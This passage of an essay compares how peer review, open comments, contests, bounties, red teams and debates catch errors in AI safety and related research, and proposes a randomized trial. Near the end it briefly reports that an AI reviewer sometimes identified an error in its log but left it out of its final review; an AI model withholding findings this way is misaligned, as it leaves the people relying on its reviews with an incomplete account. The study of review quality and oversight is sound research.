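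A statistician who read the code line by line might well have spotted the penalty, but machine learning referees don't have to open the code, and the *British Medical Journal*'s referees missed about 70% of the major errors planted in the text itself. The penalty also had a smaller effect on earlier models' 50% horizons, so a referee in March 2025 could have noticed it, checked the main graph and reasonably decided that it made little difference. It became more important as AI systems approached the end of METR's range of tasks, so someone would have had to review the method again as the models improved, which an ordinary review before publication doesn't do.

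### A critique that was partly wrong

Informal critics also make mistakes. Shortly before METR's correction, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's data with a more elaborate statistical model and claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

The argument was about how to treat tasks that take humans equally long but differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. Its success rate across all one-hour tasks might be only 70%, because the much harder ones lower the rate more than the easy ones raise it. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour if measured on tasks of average difficulty, but shorter if measured across all tasks. The critic said that METR had used the first standard and should have used the second.

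Two people who work with METR replied in the comments that METR fits its curve to the results on all its tasks, including the hard ones, so its estimates are closer to the second standard. The critic agreed that the description of METR's method had been wrong. But the claim remained in the post's title and summary, so people who didn't read the comments would still see it uncorrected.

The concession didn't settle which number was right. For one leading model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the critic's model gave about 110 minutes by the first standard and five by the second. One of the commenters, a statistician, suspected that the critic had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. (The statistician had first stated this comparison the wrong way round, and another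 reader caught it.)

Someone counting alleged errors would credit this critique with finding a serious flaw. An adjudicator would have to read the whole exchange, and could then reject the explanation without deciding the size of the horizons.

### Superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced that a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could forecast events at a superhuman level. On past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the bot was 87.7% accurate and the human crowd 87.0%. The dispute over the center's claim was mainly about leaked information.

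Critics objected within days that the bot might have seen some of the answers, which would make it look better at forecasting than it was. The events had already happened when the researchers ran the test, so GPT-4o could have learned the outcomes in training, or the bot's web searches could have returned pages updated after the events.

Danny Halawi, who had also built AI forecasting systems, ran the center's code on 324 newer questions. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141.

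This is stronger evidence than a suspicion of a leak. The newer questions may have been harder, but the crowd had to answer them too, so difficulty by itself doesn't explain why the bot fell behind. The test doesn't establish how much of the original result came from leaks, because the bot may also have been worse on these topics. But it undermined the headline claim, and Halawi could run it quickly because the center had released its code. A critic of a closed system could only have pointed out that a leak was possible.

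### Checking the proofs behind a theory

Critiques of theory can take much longer. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that very different minds, including AI systems, will tend to summarize the world using the same "natural abstractions", such as the concept of a tree. If so, it might be easier to find human concepts inside an AI system. He supported the idea with theorems in a series of forum posts.

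In March 2023, more than a year after some of the main theorems appeared, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review that worked through the mathematics and wrote out proofs in more detail. Their most important objection was that several of the theory's central claims had not been proved. Someone could have checked every line of Wentworth's theorems without discovering this, because the theorems established less than the theory required. To find the problem, the reviewers had to piece together the whole argument from many posts, which a commenter on any one of them was unlikely to do.

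### An attempt to organize reviews

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users look back at posts from an earlier year. For the 2021 posts, one of the site's organizers asked alignment researchers to use it to try a better review process for their field, which many of them had said they wanted. Users nominated 88 posts from the Alignment Forum, and the organizer hoped the ten most popular would get fairly thorough reviews.

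Rohin Shah, a prominent alignment researcher, expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and to say little about the details. Shah wrote that comments on the two forums didn't seem very good at engaging with details, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge them. This is one person's impression, but Shah had written several detailed technical reviews in the forums' comments over the previous six months.

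Shah also argued that reviewers would have to be better thinkers than the authors to fix the field's confused arguments. Another commenter objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Littlewood and colleagues' mathematics for combining software checks supports this objection. Shah agreed that the claim was too strong, but still didn't expect the reviewers to catch much.

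The organizer could have tested that prediction by counting the real errors reviewers found in the 88 posts, but nobody appears to have done so. The count would still have missed much of Shah's own reviewing. The work Shah was most optimistic about was usually papers rather than forum posts, and Shah sent comments on it privately to the authors. Publishing those comments would have taken perhaps ten times as much work, because strangers would need more explanation and Shah would hold a public review to a higher standard.

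## Case records of contests, bounties and debates

The fullest public record of what changed in response to invited criticism comes from outside AI safety. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses spreadsheet models to estimate how much good a donation to each charity does. Like many AI forecasts, these models combine patchy evidence with judgment calls. GiveWell has run both a public contest and an internal "red team", a group assigned to look for flaws in the organization's own work, and afterwards reported what it had changed or expected to change.

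### GiveWell's contest

In September 2022 GiveWell offered prizes for critiques of its models that could materially change the results. It received 49 qualifying entries and paid $99,500 in all: $20,000 for each of two first prizes, $5,000 for each of eight honorable mentions, and $500 for each of the other 39 entries. One of its researchers split the entries into 100 separate suggestions and began tracking what to do about each.

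In its announcement of the winners, GiveWell called only one of these suggestions a "likely error". It concerned a calculation of how GiveWell's grants affect other funders' spending, and it made little difference to the result. In the same entry, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present also showed that GiveWell had treated future deaths differently in two of its models without realizing it. GiveWell stood by its decision to exclude a trial they wanted included, and it had already replaced one method they criticized, though not in the published version. It expected the entry to change its estimate for a water chlorination program by very roughly 5 to 10%. It did not expect any entry to change which charities it recommended.

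The announcement doesn't give verdicts on all 100 suggestions, so nobody can calculate the contest's precision from it. Some entrants proposed things GiveWell was already doing, because the relevant calculation was in another spreadsheet or had a confusing name. Several correctly suspected a flaw in how GiveWell calculated deaths in its model of mosquito nets, but GiveWell thought none of them had identified the precise problem, which it had fixed internally months earlier. A generous judge would count those entries as catching the error, but they probably added almost nothing to what GiveWell had already caught.

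Winning entries can also be wrong. In *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions*, a researcher who had worked on a meta-analysis of clean water trials questioned how Romer and Romer Present's winning entry had combined two kinds of evidence. For one program in Kenya, trials that counted deaths suggested that chlorination cut child mortality by about 8%, while indirect evidence from diarrhea suggested 3.5%. Romer and Romer Present weighted each estimate by its statistical precision, which put three-quarters of the weight on the indirect one and gave 4.6%. The researcher would have given more weight to the trials that measured deaths. Equal weights would have given 5.75%, slightly above GiveWell's original 5.6%, and the entry's criticism would have been much weaker for this program.

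The other first prize went to Noah Haber, for an entry about the optimizer's curse. Suppose two programs are each worth 10 units per dollar. The estimate for one is always 10, and the estimate for the other is equally likely to be 5 or 15. A funder who picks whichever looks better will choose the uncertain program half the time, and will overestimate its value by 50% each time. Haber recommended modelling the uncertainty and ranking programs by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results.

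A year later, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell declined to do this, although it was the main recommendation of a critique to which it had awarded $20,000. GiveWell argued that it already marks down suspicious inputs, so a second penalty would over-correct. For instance, it counts only 13% of the effect that one study found deworming had on adult income. It agreed to publish ranges more often but did not expect this to shift its grants much. GiveWell also conceded that it will probably never know which approach is better, because nobody observes the true values. For the same reason, no adjudicator could easily decide whether GiveWell or the critique was right.

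The criticism that GiveWell expected at the time to have the largest effect came from outside the contest. Two months before the contest opened, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefits of deworming should fade over time in GiveWell's model instead of staying constant. GiveWell expected this change to lower its estimate for deworming by 10 to 30%, and thought it would have influenced $2 million to $8 million in funding. It paid the institute $20,000 for helping to inspire the contest.

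### GiveWell's red team

From August to November 2023, about five GiveWell researchers spent two weeks full-time critiquing each of GiveWell's four top charities. Most had little experience with the programs. Colleagues who knew the programs answered their questions, and one to four outside experts reviewed the research on each charity. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell predicted that fixing them would add $5 million to $40 million in grants in 2024 and prevent a similar amount in other grants.

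GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, checked that prediction. By its rough estimate, the red team led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million in grants, out of about $340 million.

Most of this came from a single mistake. GiveWell had relied on one source for how many people diseases kill in each place, without comparing it with others. For malaria deaths among young children in Chad, a United Nations estimate was about 2.5 times as high. After looking into it, GiveWell directed over $29 million to malaria programs there. It attributes $34 million of the added grants and $14 million of the prevented ones to checking several sources. (The figures are loose. One of GiveWell's examples of a grant it decided against was a $20 million net campaign in Nigeria,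 which is more than the $14 million total.)

Another mistake changed an estimate substantially but did not change the grants. GiveWell had assumed, from trials about 30 years old, that only around 5% of people would get mosquito nets without a free distribution campaign. It now thinks that 23 to 29% of children under five in four African countries would sleep under nets anyway. This makes the campaigns 20 to 25% less cost-effective, though they still looked good enough to fund. Judging the red team only by how much grant money it moved would miss this error, but a donor comparing charities would want to know about it.

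The red team also missed things. An outside critic later raised a concern it had not flagged, arguing that the evidence for vitamin A supplements suffers from publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to get published.

| | Contest, 2022 | Red team, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | Anyone who wanted to enter | Staff, with some outside experts |
| Work examined | Any cost-effectiveness model | The four top charities |
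| Direct cost | $99,500 in prizes | About 40 weeks of staff time, plus colleagues' help |
| Problems recorded | 100 suggestions | 4 mistakes and 10 areas needing work |
| Effect reported | Forecast soon after: 5–10% change for one program | Estimate two years later: $37 million added, $20 million prevented |

These records seem to show that a red team is far better than a contest, and the two may have cost about the same. If a week of a researcher's time costs $2,500, which is a guess, 40 weeks cost $100,000.

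But this was not a controlled comparison. The two groups examined different work in different years, and red team members could ask a colleague what a confusing cell in a spreadsheet meant. GiveWell forecast the contest's effects within months, before it had finished investigating the suggestions, whereas it had two years to follow up on the red team's findings. Some of the $57 million therefore reflects the follow-up rather than the initial discovery. GiveWell also estimated both effects itself and could not observe which grants it would have made without the red team.

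The red team also did its work after the contest and drew on it. One of its ten areas was how GiveWell models the spread of disease among unvaccinated people, which Yannish Naik and Samantha Field had raised in a contest entry. A fair test would have given the red team and the contest entrants the same models at the same time and kept them from seeing each other's findings.

GiveWell has since tried using AI as a much cheaper critic. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that each AI review takes about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly for grantmakers to read the output. On water chlorination, the AI produced about 15 critiques, and the water team found four worth considering. None seemed likely to have a major impact.

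### The AI Worldviews Contest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a larger contest about AI. Entrants had to address either the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, or the probability that losing control of AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe if someone developed it by 2070. AGI here meant, roughly, AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Beforehand, Open Philanthropy published the range of its judges' opinions, which was about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second.

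The judges gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs about these questions and 33% to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. Finding mistakes in Open Philanthropy's published reports was not a criterion in itself, so an entrant who found a broken formula in one would have scored well only if fixing it changed a judge's opinion about AI.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 submissions, and six winners shared $225,000. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He didn't say there whether any judge's probability had changed. When a reader asked how the results had affected Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that he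 wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". Another reader then asked which judges had changed their minds and how, but no judge appears to have published a before-and-after figure.

That is a pity, because the contest was set up to measure exactly this. The judges already had probabilities, and two more numbers from each of them would have shown how far the winning essays had moved them. (It would still have measured persuasion. A judge whose estimate falls from 30% to 10% may have corrected a mistake or made one.)

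Readers disputed several of the winners. One of the two first-prize essays argued that people who expect AI to make them rich or kill them soon have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates would be high after inflation if markets expected either. Because rates were low, it concluded that either such AI was not close or the markets were wrong. Critics replied that markets could easily be wrong about something most investors had never considered. Matthew Barnett commented that investors might save more if they expected longer lives or feared missing out on enormous returns. Interest rates could then fall, in which case low rates would not show what markets expect.

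Another winner, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, combined many people's probabilities for the separate steps that lead to catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla objected that it had treated each person's answers for different steps as independent. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their overall probabilities are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging the answers at each step first gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. The second method also counts combinations that neither person believes, such as 90% for one step and 10% for the other. The objection is easy to check, and Sevilla raised it as an unpaid commenter after the judges had awarded the prize.

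As with GiveWell, the criticism the sponsor valued most came from outside the contest. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament that had finished before the contest began, and called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason for sponsors to reward good unsolicited criticism as well as hold contests.

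### Paying for errors

Some programs pay people to find errors. The psychologist Ruben Arslan first tried an anonymous form on which anyone could report mistakes in his papers. It drew one submission, which led to an erratum. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he then offered money to people who found errors, an idea he borrowed from software companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws.

ERROR, a larger version based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in influential published papers. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports that the program planned to cover more than 100 papers in four years. A reviewer who finds nothing receives at least $285, and one who finds significant errors receives more than $1,000. If the review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper, the reviewer gets an extra $2,835.

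ERROR has produced results slowly. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported that in mid-2024 it had completed one review and had 12 under way. *ERЯOR*, the abstract of a 2026 talk by the program's leader, still lists estimating the benefits and costs of funding such work as a goal, so the program has not yet shown whether paying people to find errors is worth the money.

ERROR's most useful feature for measurement is that it pays reviewers even when they find nothing. In an ordinary bounty, people who read the work and find no mistakes don't report it, so nobody knows how many looked. ERROR assigns a reviewer to each paper, so it can eventually report the share of checked papers with a significant error. That share will probably be too low for science as a whole, because authors have to agree to take part, and those who suspect their own work are the most likely to refuse.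 Estimating the reviewers' recall would require a second reviewer to check the same papers or someone to plant errors in them.

Any payment rule also influences which errors people look for. A bounty hunter's expected pay per hour is roughly

(chance of finding an error × chance the judges confirm it × reward) / hours of work.

In an invented example, checking a scoring script takes ten hours, with a 30% chance of finding a bug, a 95% chance that the judges confirm it and a reward of $500, so the expected pay is about $14 an hour. Working out whether an experiment on a small model really supports a claim about future AI takes 40 hours, with a 50% chance of finding a serious problem but only a 20% chance that the judges agree it is one. Even with a reward of $2,000, the expected pay is $5 an hour. Sensible bounty hunters will check the script, although the conceptual problem may matter much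 more.

Bounties are likely to turn up mistakes that are quick to verify, such as the wrong answers that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam paid people to report. A sponsor can raise the reward for conceptual errors, as the AI 2027 forecasters in effect did by paying for a long critique of their model, but judges still have to decide which arguments are right. If sponsors pay more for severe errors, reviewers gain by exaggerating severity, so someone else should rate it.

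Prizes for persuasion create the opposite problem. Entrants have little reason to look for a wrong sign in an appendix, because finding one will rarely change anyone's mind about the future of AI. An essay with a large and surprising thesis has a better chance of winning. The Worldviews winners argued from interest rates, evolution and historical base rates, and none of their titles refers to a mistake in a particular report. The two designs could work well together, but a sponsor who runs only one shouldn't conclude that the other kind of error is rare because few entries report it.

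### Experiments with AI debaters

In theory, debates expose errors because two people arguing for opposite answers each have a reason to look for the other's mistakes. A listener who could not have found the mistakes alone may be able to recognize them once a debater points them out. Most experiments on debate use AI debaters, because researchers hope that debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

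In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote passages, and a tool verified the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

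Debate's advantage came partly from the debaters having a text that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat a single AI adviser that had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where only the debaters had the text, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on real disputes rather than stories. People judging claims about COVID-19 were more accurate after reading a debate between two AI systems than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

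These debate experiments are much stronger evidence than the contests because they are controlled and have known right answers. But they measure whether a judge picks the right answer, usually from two options, and they don't count the errors caught. If a paper has ten errors and a debater has to argue that its conclusion is wrong, pointing out one decisive error is enough to win, and raising the other nine would take time and might distract the judge. A debate could therefore produce the right verdict on the paper while leaving most of its errors unmentioned. A debater may also win with a bad argument for a true conclusion, and the experiment would record that as a success.

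### Debates between researchers

When researchers debate the future of AI, there are no known answers to check their claims against. In late 2021, MIRI published long written conversations between its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and several researchers who disagreed with him. One of them, Paul Christiano, expected AI to transform the economy quickly but fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt jump. The two had trouble finding near-term events that they would predict differently. This was informative because readers might have assumed that such different views would lead to very different predictions.

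Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two equally should now, by Bayes' rule, give about two-thirds of the weight to Yudkowsky's view and one-third to Christiano's. That is a modest shift, and it doesn't identify which of Christiano's arguments was mistaken.

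The Forecasting Research Institute has measured opinions more systematically. Its 2022 tournament, which Open Philanthropy rewarded, had 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters. They exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to persuade one another, but their views hardly converged, and they disagreed most about AI.

In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people from the two sides and asked them to look for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially toward the other. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They expected that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes by 2030 would narrow the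 gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

The exchange did clarify what they disagreed about, which the figures for 2100 alone would not have shown. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the concerned group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might do severe damage and in what form, and less about whether it could.

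Neither the MIRI conversations nor the institute's projects produced a count of errors. As with the Carlsmith reviews, the estimates were too far apart for everyone to be right, and informed people argued for months without establishing who was wrong.

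## A study that would compare the mechanisms directly

The evidence so far rests on different papers, reviewers and definitions of an error. A fair comparison of refereeing and informal review would require assigning AI safety manuscripts to each kind of review at random and judging every alleged error by the same standard. Researchers in other fields have already tried most parts of this design.

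### Assigning the manuscripts

The organizers would recruit authors who have finished a manuscript but not yet posted it, and who agree to be randomly assigned a kind of review. If authors could choose, those with the soundest work might all pick the public forum, and commenters would then seem bad at finding errors. Before assigning reviews, the organizers would group the manuscripts by type (proof, experiment or argument) and by the author's prominence, since famous authors attract more commenters. They would then randomize within each group.

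| Condition | Who reads the manuscript | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Refereeing | Two or three people whom a real venue appoints | The venue's usual rate, if any |
| Open comments | Any registered reader who wants to | None |
| Commissioned review | Two or three experts whom the organizers ask to look for errors | A fixed fee |
| Bounty | Any registered reader who wants to | The same budget, paid out per confirmed error |

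The study has to count every manuscript, including those nobody reads. If a referee never replies or a post gets no comments, the score is zero errors found. Dropouts are a known weakness of such studies. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* rated the risk of bias from dropouts as high in all four trials of reviewer training that it covers.

Refereeing and commissioned review are both private, so the same manuscript could go through both at once. Neither would then have the advantage of easier papers, and the organizers would see what each adds to the other. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* is a medical precedent. It used 120 trial reports to compare journals' usual process with trained junior researchers using an online checklist, and the junior researchers were more accurate at spotting inadequate reporting.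 Comments are harder to pair with refereeing because referees might read them.

### Planted and natural errors

Each manuscript would contain about five planted errors, so that the organizers know how many there are to find. The author should help plant them, because the author can confirm that each one is wrong and change the text, code and tables to match.

Zubeldia and colleagues provide a template, with four types of error at three levels from subtle to blatant. In mathematics, for example, the levels ranged from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense. But these levels mostly describe how obvious an error is. A safety trial should also record whether the error is material, since a subtle sign error can invalidate a theorem and an obvious typo usually changes nothing. The trial should also include omissions, the only errors that every AI system missed in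 Litvak's test. The organizers must keep the list of errors secret until the trial ends and use new papers for any repeat.

Natural errors show whether the results hold for mistakes that authors actually make. Once the reviews are in, two auditors who haven't seen them would separately check the original manuscript, with the code and data and plenty of time. The errors they confirm would form a reference list, and the organizers would compare how much of it each kind of review had found. That share only approximates recall, because the auditors will miss errors too. But the same list is used for every kind of review, so the comparison is reasonably fair unless the auditors tend to miss the same errors as one of them. Authors would receive the audit at the end, which gives them a reason to take part.

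### Judging the allegations

The organizers would put all the alleged errors into one list, merge duplicates and rewrite each in the same plain format, so that judges can't tell a referee's objection from a bounty hunter's. Two expert judges would then decide whether each error is real and whether it is material, and a third would settle disagreements. To make materiality easier to judge, authors would state beforehand which conclusions, headline numbers and decisions rest on their work.

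The third judge is necessary even for fairly objective claims. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a human audit and an AI audit of 340 statistical claims, which agreed on 86% of them. A further check resolved the disagreements and found errors in both audits.

The trial would report these results for each condition:

- Recall, separately for each type of error and for material errors.
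- Precision.
- Delay, as the share of errors reported within one, four and 12 weeks. An average delay would leave out the errors that nobody found.
- Cost per material error, with an estimate of unpaid hours.
- Corrections that authors made within six months. Only natural errors count here, because authors already know about the planted ones.

The organizers should also run one good AI reviewer on every manuscript. This costs very little and would show what human reviewers find that the AI reviewer misses, which anyone deciding whether to pay for human review needs to know.

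### How many manuscripts

Suppose refereeing has a recall of 30%, roughly what medical referees achieved, and the organizers want to be able to tell this from a recall of 45%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (this is called the study's power). If every error were independent of the others, each condition would need

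*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160 errors.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Errors in the same paper aren't independent, though. A careful referee may find most of them, and if nobody opens the paper, nobody finds any. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if errors in one paper are no more likely to share a fate than errors in different papers, and 1 if reviewers always find all of a paper's errors or none. With *m* errors per paper, the required number grows by a factor of

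1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With five errors per paper and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. Each condition then needs 224 errors, or about 45 papers, so the four conditions need 180 papers in total.

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption, and if ρ were 0.3, each condition would need 71 papers. Planting more errors has limited benefit. With ten errors per paper and a ρ of 0.1, the trial would still need 31 papers per condition, and reviewers might stop reading after the third serious problem.

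Open comments probably have a higher ρ than refereeing, because many papers get no careful reader. In the earlier invented example, commenters closely read one-fifth of the material and reported 30% of the errors there. If that fifth consists of whole papers, ρ is about 0.26. But overall recall is then only 6%, far enough below 30% that about a dozen papers per condition would reveal the difference.

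Forty-five papers per condition is enough for one planned comparison. Comparing each of the three informal mechanisms with refereeing, at the same overall risk of a false result, would take about 60 papers per condition, or 240 in total. Results would also be less precise for material errors. If two of the five errors in each paper are material, a study with 45 papers per condition could reliably distinguish a 30% detection rate from one of about 51%, but not from one of 45%.

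Recruiting authors may be harder than raising the money. If authors agreed as rarely as they did in *Nature*'s trial of public comments, the organizers would have to approach about 3,500 of them to get 180 manuscripts. If each manuscript then drew 20 allegations and two judges each spent 15 minutes on every allegation, judging would take 1,800 hours, not counting the third judge's time.

### Testing debates

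A debate is usually about one claim, so it needs its own test. The organizers could choose disputed claims that they can check but readers can't easily look up, such as whether a proof will pass a computer proof checker or whether a result will replicate on new data. Two researchers who disagree would debate each claim. Readers would randomly receive the paper alone, the paper with one written critique, or the paper with the debate, and estimate the probability that the claim is true before and after seeing this material.

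The organizers would then determine whether the claim was correct and see which readers had moved toward the right answer. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 75% takes about 150 independent judgments per group, and more if several readers judge the same claim. Someone should also count the distinct errors each debate exposes, since a debater can win by exposing only one.

Nobody can yet determine which side is right in a debate about whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070. For claims like this, the organizers could record whether readers changed their minds and whether the debaters found a question that will be resolved sooner and on which their predictions differ, though neither record would show who was wrong.

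### Objections

Planting errors deceives people who are giving their time. Referees and commissioned reviewers can agree to this in advance. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the *British Medical Journal* asked reviewers to take part in its planted-error trial. For comments and bounties, the registration page could explain that some manuscripts contain deliberate errors and that the organizers will reveal them after 12 weeks. An ethics committee should approve the wording. But people who register for an experiment are probably keener than the average forum reader, so the trial would overstate how well open comments catch errors. To measure this, the organizers could post some unaltered manuscripts on an ordinary forum and compare how many natural errors readers find there and in the trial.

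Planted errors could also spread into the literature, just as some of Gregory Kohs's false claims returned to Wikipedia after Kohs had removed them. The organizers can keep the altered copies behind a login and replace them after the 12 weeks with the correct version and a list of the errors. But they can't recall a copy that somebody has saved or fed to a language model, so they should exclude any manuscript that people might act on immediately, such as one describing a test that companies use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Authors would also have to wait 12 weeks before posting their work elsewhere, which is a serious drawback in such a fast-moving field.

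People may read differently when they know they are being studied. Godlee and colleagues found no sign of this among medical referees, but bounty hunters might look for text that seems tampered with instead of checking the argument. If bounty hunters find a much larger share of the planted errors than of the natural ones, and referees don't, the bounty hunters were probably looking for tampering. Some manuscripts should contain no planted errors, so that nobody can assume there is one to find.

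Judges will disagree about conceptual errors, and the trial can't settle those disagreements. The organizers should choose judges from different schools of thought and report disputed allegations separately. Suppose reviewers allege 60 conceptual errors, and the judges confirm 20, reject 15 and can't agree on 25. Precision is then between 33% and 75%, and a single figure would hide the disagreement. Recall is even harder to measure. The trial could measure it only for conceptual mistakes that everyone recognizes once they see them, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, and not for objections like the one about MIRI's logical obstacles.

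### The Alignment Journal as a site

A new journal, the Alignment Journal, might be willing to host part of this study. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced on October 22, 2026 that it was open for submissions (*The Alignment Journal*, 2026). It publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI, and correctness is one of its three main criteria for acceptance. Around the time of the launch, it listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers yet.

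The Alignment Journal pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. A tentative schedule from before the launch offered $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review came in ahead of a four-week deadline. The journal considered about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers, compared with about $850 in an earlier pilot for a conference called ODYSSEY. If a paper has two material errors and reviewers find 30% of them, the cost is about $5,000 per material error found at the journal's rate and $1,400 at the pilot's. These estimates assign the whole fee to finding errors, although reviewers also judge a paper's insight and value. The editors describe the payments as an experiment in incentives that they will adjust over time. They could learn more by randomly assigning reviewers to different pay schemes, including one that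 pays for confirmed errors.

Each published paper comes with a review summary (earlier called a reviewer abstract). In the pilot, one reviewer wrote it for potential readers, covering the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. One summary warned that a paper's theorems relied on strong assumptions that readers should examine carefully. Such warnings help readers, but the summaries don't record all the errors reviewers found, since authors may have fixed the worst ones before publication and rejected papers get no summary. To measure detection, researchers would need the original reports. The journal plans to keep the review discussion confidential, so reviewers and authors would have to agree to share them.

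Those original reports could be unusually good data. The Alignment Journal plans to show reviewers an AI-generated report only after they have submitted their own first report, so that they don't anchor on it. This would keep their initial findings independent enough to estimate how many errors were missed from how much the findings overlap.

The reviews wouldn't be fully independent. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, points out that even a late AI report can change what reviewers examine if they know beforehand what it will check. A reviewer may skip the algebra, for example, if they expect the software to check it. Reviewers may also consult their own AI tools, which the journal intends to allow if they disclose it. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that reviewers who privately rely on similar models will make correlated errors. Gans suggests randomly varying who receives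 the AI report and comparing how much the reviewers disagree, which doesn't require knowing the paper's true quality.

The journal could also test debates. Its editors are interested in a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu in which the author and a reviewer each try to persuade an AI arbitrator instead of each other, on the theory that following two sides of an argument is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. The editors think this is more promising for factual disputes than for disputes about a paper's importance, and they expect few enough disputes that people could check the arbitrator's rulings.

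Planted errors would work badly at the Alignment Journal, because it normally requires every submission to have a public preprint. A reviewer who compared the altered copy with the preprint would quickly find all the planted errors. The journal is better suited to studying natural errors, but it is small, and its editors admit they lack the numbers for statistical power. It also declines most benchmark papers and most evaluations of what models can do, so a study there would reveal little about errors like the one in METR's time horizons.

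The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) could supply more papers. It switched to year-round submissions in October 2026, handles hundreds of papers and emphasizes technical correctness, though most of the papers aren't about safety. A trial there would show whether the method works before anyone tried to recruit 180 safety authors.

### Records that anyone could keep

Authors, forums and reviewers can collect some of the missing evidence without running a trial. It would be most useful to record what a reader checked and found sound. For example, a commenter could write, "I spent three hours on the proof of Theorem 1 and found no mistakes. I didn't open the code." This takes a minute to write and is much better evidence than no comment at all.

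Such notes would also let researchers calculate an upper limit on recall. Suppose readers log checks of 100 proofs and report 12 real errors, and over the next two years other people find eight more errors that were already in those proofs when the first readers checked them. The first readers found 12 of at least 20 errors, so their recall was at most 60%.

When authors fix an error, they should state who found it, how, and whether they themselves already knew about it. METR's changelog, for example, leaves out who found the mistake in its time horizons. Authors could list a finder who wants to stay anonymous as "commenter", "referee" or "colleague", which is enough to compare mechanisms.

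A dated change log should give the old text, the new text and whether any conclusion changed. Forum authors often edit a post without noting the change, so later readers can't tell whether a comment was mistaken or prompted a correction. The Alignment Journal plans to generate comparisons between versions automatically, and other sites could do the same.

Reviewers could keep private logs of what they noticed, including doubts they decided not to raise. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that sometimes identified an error in its log but left it out of the final review. People presumably do this too, and a venue that collected the logs could learn whether its reviewers fail to notice errors or fail to report them. The logs should also cover AI use. In its *ai llm policy*, The Unjournal asks evaluators to explain how they used AI tools, ideally with links to their chats, and to put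 in at least eight hours of their own work.
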